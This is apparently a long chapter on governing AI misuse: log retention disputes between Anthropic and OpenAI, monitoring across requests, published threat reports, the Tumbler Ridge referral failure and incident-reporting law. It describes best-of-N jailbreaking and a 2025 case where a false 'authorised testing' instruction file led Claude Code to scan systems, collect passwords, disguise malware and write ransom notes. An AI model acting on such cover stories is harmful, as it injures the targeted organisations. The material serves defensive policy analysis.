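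A mark is also a weak warning, since only one of the 81 marked pictures in this example is deceptive. Labels show how a picture was made, and most people who generate pictures mean no harm. For some kinds of misuse, a label doesn't help the victim much anyway. A woman whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her is humiliated even if every copy is labelled "AI-generated".

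## What should be logged, for how long, and who may read it?

A watermark can show that Claude probably wrote a scam email, but not whose account it came from. To find the account, an investigator needs a log of who used the model, when and for what. Comparing logged requests can also reveal misuse that isn't apparent from any single request. But nearly all logged conversations belong to honest people, and any stored copy can leak. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether the provider has to hold that copy. By November both were offering to let the customer hold it.

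### What a useful record contains

To trace the fraudster who posed as a bank, the police would need the output, the prompt and the account identifier. The identifier points only to the marketing business whose tool he used, unless the business passes on an identifier for each of its users or keeps its own log. His network address may lead to an internet provider. Mobile operators often let many customers share one address, so an operator can identify the customer only if the log also records the exact time.

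Logs for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, should include tool calls. These are the instructions a model issues to run programs, open files or visit websites. Even if the prompt is only "test this network", the tool calls record which network the agent entered and what it copied.

OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for its API, which can contain prompts, responses and results from its filters. It deletes them after 30 days by default, unless the law requires longer storage or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

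Many business customers have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. The provider still has account details, bills and usage statistics, so it could confirm that a customer used the model at 14:05 but not what the customer asked for. It may also keep some content. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers its programming tool Claude Code, allows storage when it is needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

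### Misuse that shows only across requests

A request filter can check each prompt as it arrives without storing it, but it then misses harm that comes from a combination of prompts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, head of product policy at OpenAI, gave reporters. Somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

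Repetition is another sign. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance, 500 of them have a 92% chance of at least one success. An honest account that sends 1,000 requests a month to a filter with a 0.5% error rate will see about five wrong blocks. It would reach 20 by pure chance in about one month out of three million, so 499 blocks stand out immediately. (Real errors cluster, so a virologist might easily reach 20.)

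A count of blocked requests per account, with no stored text, is enough to catch an attacker whose requests are repeatedly blocked. It can't catch an attacker who splits a project into innocent-looking requests, because software has to compare the text of those requests to find him. Detecting a stolen login also requires comparing requests, since the thief's may look suspicious only next to the account owner's usual activity.

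The longer the provider keeps the text, the more slowly an attacker has to work to avoid detection. Suppose he sends 20 pieces, one every three days, and the software needs to see eight together to recognise the project. A 7-day log never holds more than three of them, while a 30-day log holds ten, which is enough for the software to detect him. If he knows about the 30 days, he can send one piece every six days so that the log holds only five, but his project then takes almost four months instead of two. That delay is a disadvantage if the flaw he wants to exploit may be repaired in the meantime.

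### How Anthropic and OpenAI came to disagree

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for these models and later ones of similar ability, on every platform that offered them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, this requirement applied from 9 June 2026 and overrode existing zero-retention arrangements for those models only. It made no difference to ordinary consumers, because Anthropic was already keeping their chats.

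Customers who reached the models through a cloud company had to agree as well. *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that customers whose accounts were set to zero retention got an error instead of an answer from Fable 5. To use the model, they had to switch to a setting that let Amazon share their conversations with Anthropic for up to 30 days. If a filter stopped a request and the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it, that answer fell under Opus 4.8's rules and did not go to Anthropic. An investigator would therefore see the suspicious question but not the reply.

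By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one under set conditions, such as after an automated system had flagged it, and Anthropic logged each access in a tamper-proof record. After 30 days, Anthropic deleted everything except flagged content and anything it was legally required to keep.

Many customers found these protections insufficient. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, health care providers and law firms could not adopt the models. Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it wrote that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential against attacks that span several requests.

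On 19 August, OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that compares requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses store the required data themselves. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, saying it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks.

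Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers plain zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For almost three months, those customers were therefore exempt from the monitoring Anthropic had just called essential. Perhaps it judged that large, well-known firms posed little risk. That is plausible for the firms themselves, but less so for someone using a password stolen from one of them. Commercial pressure is at least as likely an explanation.

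Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

### Who holds the conversations and who gets the alert

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a filter still checks each request on arrival. The prompt and the answer then go to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer's key encrypts them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Anthropic's automated monitor checks a rolling window of this traffic for signs of, for example, work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a stolen login. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google's own service, the cloud company runs the monitor instead, and the data never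 leaves its systems.

When the monitor finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it, looks up the conversations in the customer's own storage and decides what to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now needs its own staff to review these alerts. The firm also pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer, while Anthropic charges nothing.

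OpenAI's Private Safety Processing differs mainly in the last step. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity, which it can use to restrict the account, but doesn't see the conversation. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can check its own records and choose which ones to show OpenAI in an appeal.

OpenAI also offers to store the conversations itself. In the August preview, the customer controlled the keys to this storage and OpenAI's staff had no copy. OpenAI's current documentation calls the arrangement Private Retention and excludes human review "unless required by applicable law". If only the customer could unlock the data, OpenAI would need the customer's help to do a legally required review, so customers should ask who can use the keys and when.

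| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | On infrastructure the customer controls | On OpenAI's servers, encrypted |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless the customer opts to manage them | The customer | The customer controls the storage | The customer, according to the August preview |
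| What the provider's staff can see | Conversations that reviewers have permission to open | No conversations | Category and severity of an alert | Category and severity of an alert |
| What an investigator can recover later | Everything for 30 days, flagged content for longer | Whatever the customer has kept | Whatever the customer has kept, plus OpenAI's alert | Stored conversations, if someone can unlock them |
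| Status in early December 2026 | In force for organisations without an exemption | Public beta, with Microsoft Foundry still to come | Available to approved customers who meet technical requirements | OpenAI can impose it on particular customers for particular models |

OpenAI's promise to preserve zero retention also has limits. Under its documentation, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a specific customer after written notice. The customer's conversations then go into Private Retention or, if OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, into Safety Retention, under which OpenAI may keep flagged content and have people read it. The two companies' policies are closer than they were in August, because each now lets trusted customers hold their own data and has a stricter regime for others.

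Some headlines described Anthropic's change as the end of its retention requirement. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, had already argued before the announcement that where a mandatory copy is kept is a separate question from whether one is required. That still seems right, because software cannot compare this week's requests with last week's unless somebody has stored something about last week's. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research makes the same point in a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He summarises OpenAI's approach as leaving the case with the customer and the alert with the vendor, and adds that this is not, and was never meant to be, a forensic record.

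### When the customer is the problem

Customer-held logs work best when the customer is a victim. If a thief steals a bank's password and uses its account to attack other firms, the bank wants to know and has the staff to investigate. These logs work badly when the customer is the offender, because an alert sent to a company that a criminal gang set up warns the gang. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity of the flagged activity and could close the account. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer and doesn't specify what its own enforcement staff receive.

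Ansari (2026) describes this weakness more generally in *Beyond Training*. He rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of models, and finds that major providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. But those 15 are ready only if the deployer cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Both companies approve organisations before granting these terms, which reduces the danger and makes a weaker safeguard afterwards tolerable. A small business with careless sign-up checks should not get the same terms as a bank, however much it values its privacy, because the fraudster is the business's customer and the provider would see even less of what he does.

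A log that the customer keeps is also weaker evidence if the customer can alter it. To address this, the provider could keep only a hash of each conversation, like the one in signed metadata. An investigator who later obtains the conversation from the customer could recompute the hash and check whether it matches. Before hashing, the provider should add a long random number to each text and leave that number with the customer, so that nobody can use the hash to test guesses about what a user wrote.

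### How long, and how much

The amount of data a thief could steal from a provider depends on how much the provider stores at any one time. Keeping all traffic for two years instead of 30 days means storing over 24 times as much. But if the provider keeps only the 0.5% of requests that its filter flags, two years of flagged requests amount to less than four days of ordinary traffic.

Keeping flagged content for longer than the rest therefore adds little exposure. Adding two years of flagged content to a 30-day log of everything increases the amount stored by only about 12%. However, flagged content is more sensitive than average and mostly innocent. The filter discussed earlier caught 9 malicious requests in a million and wrongly stopped 5,000 honest ones, so 99.8% of the two-year archive would come from honest users.

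Reviewers could delete the false alarms. If a provider handles a million requests a day and 5,009 are flagged, reviewing them at two minutes each takes 167 hours, or about 21 people working full-time. Storage costs little by comparison. At 10 kilobytes per request, the provider would accumulate 300 gigabytes in 30 days, although agents that read large files produce far more.

| Approach | Detecting misuse | Evidence afterwards | Exposure in a breach | Main cost |
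|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for a short time | Good for patterns that fit inside the window | Complete, but gone if the complaint comes late | 30 days of everyone's conversations in one place | Securing the data; lost customers |
| Flagged content for a long time | Good for repeat offenders, poor for anything the filter missed | Lasts for years, but without the innocent-looking messages around it | Small in volume, high in sensitivity | Staff to remove false alarms |
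| Logs held by customers | As good as central logs within one customer, probably weaker across customers | Depends on the customer's honesty and deletion policy | Spread over many companies, some with poor security | Staff and storage at each customer |
| Summaries without content | Good for counts and known patterns | Supports a ban, but rarely shows what happened | Low, though it can reveal suspicions about a person | Wrong alerts are hard to contest |

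A short log can expire before anyone notices a fraud. If a fraudster generates an email on 1 March and a victim answers it, the victim might not notice the payment until a bank statement arrives on 2 April. A log kept for 30 days would have been deleted on 31 March. The filter probably found nothing wrong with the email, in which case no flagged copy exists either. A 90-day log would help investigators of ordinary fraud considerably, but it would leave three times as much data exposed. An order to preserve data helps only if it arrives before the deletion date.

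Stored text also lets a provider search for signs of misuse that it didn't know about when the text was logged. If investigators learn in May how a criminal group phrases its requests, they can look for earlier examples and perhaps find other accounts. A summary from April contains only what the software was set to look for at the time. Such searches are the main argument for keeping content, and they matter most for new kinds of attack.

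For the most capable models, a reasonable arrangement would be to keep full logs for 30 to 90 days, keep flagged cases longer if a person has confirmed them, and keep summaries of everything else. The provider should hold the content unless it has verified the customer and the customer has enough staff to handle alerts. The case for overriding a customer's wish for zero retention is weak when a model adds little to what a criminal can already do. Anthropic's rule is consistent with this, since it covers only the company's strongest models.

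### What the law requires and forbids

The EU AI Act's record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that sort job applicants or assess who gets credit, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

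None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The duties do little against deliberate misuse even then. Neither a general-purpose chatbot nor a marketing tool is high-risk in itself, so these articles do not require anyone to keep the fraudster's prompts. The required logs are meant for spotting risks and monitoring how the system works, which may not require the full text of a conversation. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

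A bank that uses a hosted model to assess loan applicants will have to keep six months of records. It will have to store these itself if the provider keeps logs for only 30 days or not at all.

Data-protection law limits logging. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis and a stated purpose for storing personal data, and forbids keeping more data than the purpose requires or keeping it longer than necessary. Health data and some other categories need an additional justification. The regulation sets no fixed retention period. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate interest, so a provider could defend a 30-day log by showing that shorter storage would miss serious attacks. Keeping everyone's chats for two years would be harder to defend.

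CX Today's explanation that storing such data violates GDPR is therefore too broad. Anthropic more convincingly says that its customers have to notify their own clients and change contracts before adding another company that holds their data, and that some rules restrict who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. OpenAI's documentation suggests that contracts can solve part of this in the United States, since customers with a suitable health-care agreement may process patient data on certain services even where OpenAI retains it. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology, so companies have to guess what regulators will accept.

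### The privacy objection

The strongest critics of logging oppose keeping any stored copy. Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* argues that prompts are certain never to leak or reach a court only if nobody has stored them. It introduces OpenPCC, a technical standard meant to hide prompts and outputs from everyone involved in running the model, and to keep users anonymous by concealing traces such as payments and the timing of requests.

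The argument is correct but incomplete. Encryption and promises lower the risk of a leak but cannot remove it, and a government could use a log created to find bioweapon makers to find dissidents. People may also stop asking about an illness or a crime they witnessed if they think someone will read the question. But a provider that followed the standard fully could not compare one user's requests over time or ban anyone effectively. If a model can break into a hospital's network, the people in that hospital also have an interest in whether its use is logged, and they did not agree to let an attacker stay anonymous.

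Better technology could narrow the conflict. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. In such a design, the monitoring program runs in a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. The chip calculates and signs a hash of the program. The customer's key service releases the decryption key only if the hash matches a version the customer has approved. The program then reads the conversations and sends out only, say, a category and a severity.

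Customers then no longer have to take a company's word that its staff don't read their conversations, but they still have to trust the chip maker and whoever inspected the program. Every update changes the program's hash, so somebody has to approve each new version. A bad update could send out whole conversations. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the open problems. Appeals are especially awkward because the user may have to reveal the private conversation to prove it was harmless.

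Providers could also show that retention is justified. In its announcement, Anthropic cites "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but doesn't say how many attacks it found only by comparing requests over time. It could publish that number without naming anyone, along with the number of conversations its staff opened and the share that turned out to be innocent. If 30 days of storage reveals little misuse that a filter would have missed, Anthropic should shorten the period. An outside auditor could check the figures and confirm that the data is deleted.

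The new systems keep a company's secrets from its AI provider, but they give the company's security team a searchable record of what its employees asked. An employee who asks the work chatbot about a pregnancy may worry more about the employer than about Anthropic. Consumers get neither system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention never covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, so a patient who describes symptoms from home has weaker protection than a bank drafting a press release. Automated review, with a record of every time a human reviewer opens a chat, would work equally well for consumer accounts, and it would let the provider keep the logs it needs to find misuse there.

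## How is misuse found and stopped once a model is in use?

When a provider finds signs of misuse, it can investigate the account, look for other accounts in the same operation and ban them all. It can also warn the people at risk, inform the police and fix the safeguard that failed. Providers have ended many operations this way, though often only after the first victims had lost money or data, and nobody knows how many other operations they miss.

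### From a flag to a ban

Many investigations start with an automated flag. A reviewer then reads enough of the conversations to tell a criminal from a legitimate user, such as a crime novelist, and decides whether to dismiss the flag, restrict the account or pass the case to investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists other sources of leads, including intelligence partners and public information.

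Leads from outside an AI company matter because the company sees only part of a scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles, forge legal notices and translate messages to targets. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service can notice an account that writes to hundreds of strangers, while the AI company may see only requests to translate friendly messages.

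Large operations usually use several accounts, so investigators look for accounts that share a payment card, device, network address or wording. One shared feature is weak evidence of a link. If two unrelated accounts have a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a feature, a search through a million accounts produces about 1,000 false matches. Requiring a match on a second, independent feature that is equally rare reduces that to about one. But features are often not independent. Colleagues in one office may share both a network and a company card, and a careless investigator could ban all of them for what one did.

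Linking accounts can reveal very large operations. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to copy its model by distillation (training another model on its answers). Banning these accounts one at a time, as each attracted attention, would have achieved very little.

After a ban, the provider can pass on what it has learned. OpenAI shared signals from the Cambodian case with other companies and the authorities. These can include web addresses, phone numbers and traces of malicious software, which others can search for in their own systems. Warning the victims is at least as useful. An attacker's prompts often name the company under attack, so the AI provider may know about a break-in before the company does.

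### The data-extortion operation of 2025

A user can do a lot of damage before being banned. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The attacker gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped collect passwords, and disguised attack software so that security programs would not recognise it. Once the attacker had copied an organisation's files, Claude analysed them to help decide how much to demand. The attacker threatened to publish the files, whereas ordinary ransomware locks them. Claude also wrote the ransom notes,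 and the demands sometimes exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details with the authorities. These steps stopped further attacks from those accounts but couldn't recover the stolen files.

The cover story worked because honest security testers make the same early requests as a thief. The ransom note distinguishes the two, since no honest tester would write one to a client. By the time a monitor can connect the note to the break-in, the thief has the first victim's data, but the provider can still protect the next victim.

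### What the threat reports of 2026 show

AI companies now regularly publish cases of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including computer break-ins, political influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cyber cases as cheaper versions of existing attacks.

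OpenAI has concentrated more on scams and propaganda. CyberScoop counted four covert influence operations and three romance scams in OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, used to write posts opposing new data centres in the United States. OpenAI found no evidence that the posts spread meaningfully beyond the operation.

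OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August. The company's investigators traced AI-generated social media posts to the website of the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank whose index of national sovereignty favored Russia. Of 36 articles sampled from the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two operations that went further. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian-run research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and seven invented journalists used to place articles for Iran. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated the two operations 4 and 5 out of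 6, its first high-impact ratings.

| Operation | Source | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Scam network in Cambodia | OpenAI | Possibly hundreds of targets; scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars |
| Promotion of the "Burke Institute" | OpenAI | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Invented journalists, Iran | Antoniuk | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
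| Espionage linked to Russia | Anthropic | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail taken from at least eight |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Anthropic | Over a terabyte taken from one technology company; data on about 200 client organisations taken from another |
| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan, including two students | Anthropic | About 50 organisations targeted; student records taken from an education company |
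| One French-speaking political activist | Anthropic | About 140,000 records taken from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions |

In all of these cases the operators had reached real targets before the provider stopped them. Google may have been quicker at least once. In May 2026, it announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which is code that exploits a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Google has the advantage that it can also learn about attacks from the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as on the use of Google's Gemini models.

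The cases also show that a ban may do little to hinder an operation. ChatGPT did not write the Burke Institute's articles, and the Latin American centre's employees seem to have produced much of its research themselves. Without ChatGPT, the operators lose a convenient tool for translating and writing but keep their website and staff. Exposing them probably helped more than banning them, because an editor who knows that a journalist is invented can stop publishing his work.

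### What the companies' reports cannot show

Each company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. The reports are therefore good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen but poor evidence of how common each kind is. A rise in published cases could come from more misuse, better detection or a larger team of investigators.

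Even a large set of misuse cases can be unrepresentative. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. But the analysis included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. If a provider banned 1,000 minor offenders and 100 serious ones, and had enough detail on 10% of the minor cases and 80% of the serious ones, its analysis would cover 100 minor cases and 80 serious ones. Serious cases would then make up 44% of those analysed, but only 9% of all those banned. Trends over time are more reliable, as long as cases are selected in the same way throughout.

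These cases include only misuse that was detected. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in them, apart from one distillation campaign. That could be because the stronger safeguards on these models work, because attackers had less time to use the models (Fable 5 came out only in June), or because the best attackers avoided detection.

Providers could estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing independent sources, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If a provider's own tools find 60 scam networks, messaging services report 40, and 12 are on both lists, the total is about 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two sources together found 88, so they missed about 112. The true total is higher if clumsy networks are easier for both sources to find. Publishing such estimates would be more informative than publishing more case studies.

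### Slow reviews and users who come back

Attackers can act much faster than reviewers. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reads the flag the next morning is too late to help that victim, so for this kind of misuse the provider needs software that suspends a session immediately and lets a person review it afterwards. Such software will also interrupt the work of some honest security testers.

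A ban works only if the user stays away. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, but the operators of both Russian campaigns got access through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that one operation may use different models at different stages. No single provider then sees the whole operation, and users banned by one provider may just move their work to another.

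Some attackers use stolen accounts. Many customers' programs identify themselves to a model with an API key, a secret code that works like a password. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys, mixing his requests with theirs. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Closing the account would punish the victim of the theft, and the attacker would switch to another key. The provider instead has to cancel the key, tell the customer and look for the same behaviour under other keys.

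Anthropic's September report also describes criminals who steal API keys to sell and a fraud operation that automated identity checks to open verified accounts. A determined group that has been banned can therefore buy new access. Bans still raise its costs, and they probably work best against amateurs who have only their own name and credit card.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school before committing suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

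The Wall Street Journal described the decision later that month. OpenAI's automated system had flagged conversations in which the user, over several days, described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only when there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company decided that the conversations did not meet this threshold. It contacted the police after the shooting.

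The flag, the review and the ban had all worked, but OpenAI didn't alert the police. Someone who describes shootings for days without mentioning a date may be dangerous, but a company that sees only the chats can rarely tell whether an attack is imminent. The police could have compared the chats with other information. Officers had been to the user's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once removed guns, which later went back to their owner. A referral would have given them a reason to look again, although nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack eight months later.

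The ban itself also failed, because the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI found it only after the police had released the attacker's name.

In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, OpenAI set out looser criteria for referring users to the police. A user no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time. OpenAI said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

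OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It said it would restrict detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks for users of any age. When a user's recent chats contained warning signs, ChatGPT would also become more cautious with information that could be misused. These measures could take effect before a referral, when the company may know too little to justify calling the police.

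### How many people should a provider report?

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many cases its staff reviewed, or how many referrals led the police to a real danger, outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a good place for these figures.

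Reporting every user who writes about killing, as a provider might want to do after a case like Tumbler Ridge, would produce many false reports. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious violence. If reviewers identify 80 of the 100 and wrongly pick one in 100,000 of the others, the provider reports 80 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. A looser threshold might identify 90 but wrongly pick one in 10,000 of the others. The provider would then report about 10,000 harmless people, roughly 9,000 more than before, to find ten more dangerous ones.

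A false report to the police can do serious harm. Armed officers may turn up at the home of a horror writer or of someone in a mental-health crisis, and people who hear of this may stop telling anyone about violent thoughts. In some countries, the police are a danger to the user. Many weak reports also make it harder for the police to notice an urgent one. Overworked reviewers can dismiss a real threat after a hundred false alarms, or pass on everything to avoid blame.

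The old threshold still seems too strict, mainly because it requires a threat to be "imminent". A better rule would let the provider refer a credible threat even if its date is unknown, after a second reviewer trained in violence prevention has read the whole history. For weaker signs, the provider could limit what the model will discuss, point the user to help and watch for a new account from the same user.

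### Repairing the safeguard or withdrawing the model

The provider can also learn from a case how its safeguard failed. It can train a better filter on the attacker's conversations, then test that filter on past traffic to count the similar cases it finds and the honest requests it would have blocked. But attackers adapt too. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Attackers will probably also soon get around a filter that looks for the exact wording of the last attack.

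If no repair is ready, the provider of a hosted model can withdraw it. Withdrawal stops all misuse and all honest use, so its targetedness ratio is 1, and it is worthwhile only if the harm from misuse exceeds the value of honest use. In the earlier request filter example, withdrawal would destroy ten times as much value as it saved.

Withdrawal makes more sense as a short pause while the provider closes a dangerous gap, or when it applies only to a single feature or access tier. Users can go back to an older version in the meantime. Even the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted only weeks.

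### Deadlines for telling governments

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from its code on marking content, sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

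| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
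| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In California, the ordinary report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the 24-hour warning to a suitable authority, such as the police. Under the EU code, reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The provider has to send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

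SB 53 probably would not have covered either of the cases above. For misuse, it mainly covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The extortionist directed his attacks himself, and eight people died in Tumbler Ridge. The EU code has a much lower threshold, so a similar extortion campaign or shooting in Europe could require a report if the model had contributed to the harm. But neither would have required OpenAI to report the user in June 2025, when no harm had yet occurred.

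The deadlines also start only when the provider learns of the incident, which gives a careless company an advantage over one that investigates. To counter this, the EU code calls for providers to search for incidents, for example in police and media reports.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to give policymakers more evidence about AI risks, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary. The summary may contain very few cases of misuse because the reporting threshold is high. The public will still depend on what companies choose to publish about ordinary fraud and hacking.

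## When can misuse be traced to a person?

A provider can ban an account without knowing who uses it, but a court can act only against a particular person or organisation. Attribution means tracing a harmful act or piece of content to a model, an account and finally a person or group. With hosted models, the usual obstacle is identifying the account's user, because offenders often use accounts they have stolen, bought or opened with false papers. Even a complete trace achieves little if no court can act against the offender.

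### Four links from the harm to a court

A trace that ends in court has four links, and each needs different evidence.

| Link | Evidence | Condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or content to model | A watermark, a match with stored outputs, prompts on a seized device | Somebody marked or stored the output | No mark; heavy rewriting |
| Model to account | Logs of prompts, outputs, tool calls and times | The logs still exist and the provider can search them | Expired logs; zero data retention; a model on the user's own machine |
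| Account to person | Identity check, payment card, network address, device | The details are genuine and only one person used the account | Stolen or resold accounts; false papers; a key that a whole business shares |
| Person to court | Proof of identity and intent | The court has jurisdiction and can reach the person or his assets | A foreign state that won't cooperate, or that employs the offender |

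Investigators don't have to establish the links in this order. In the bank scam, the police might first follow the stolen money to the fraudster, then seize his laptop and read his chats there.

Many traces stop at a key shared by a whole business, as might happen with the marketing business in the bank scam. Anthropic wants government agencies to request data directly from its customers where possible. This is sensible if the customer is honest, but it has the same weakness as customer-held logs if the customer is the offender.

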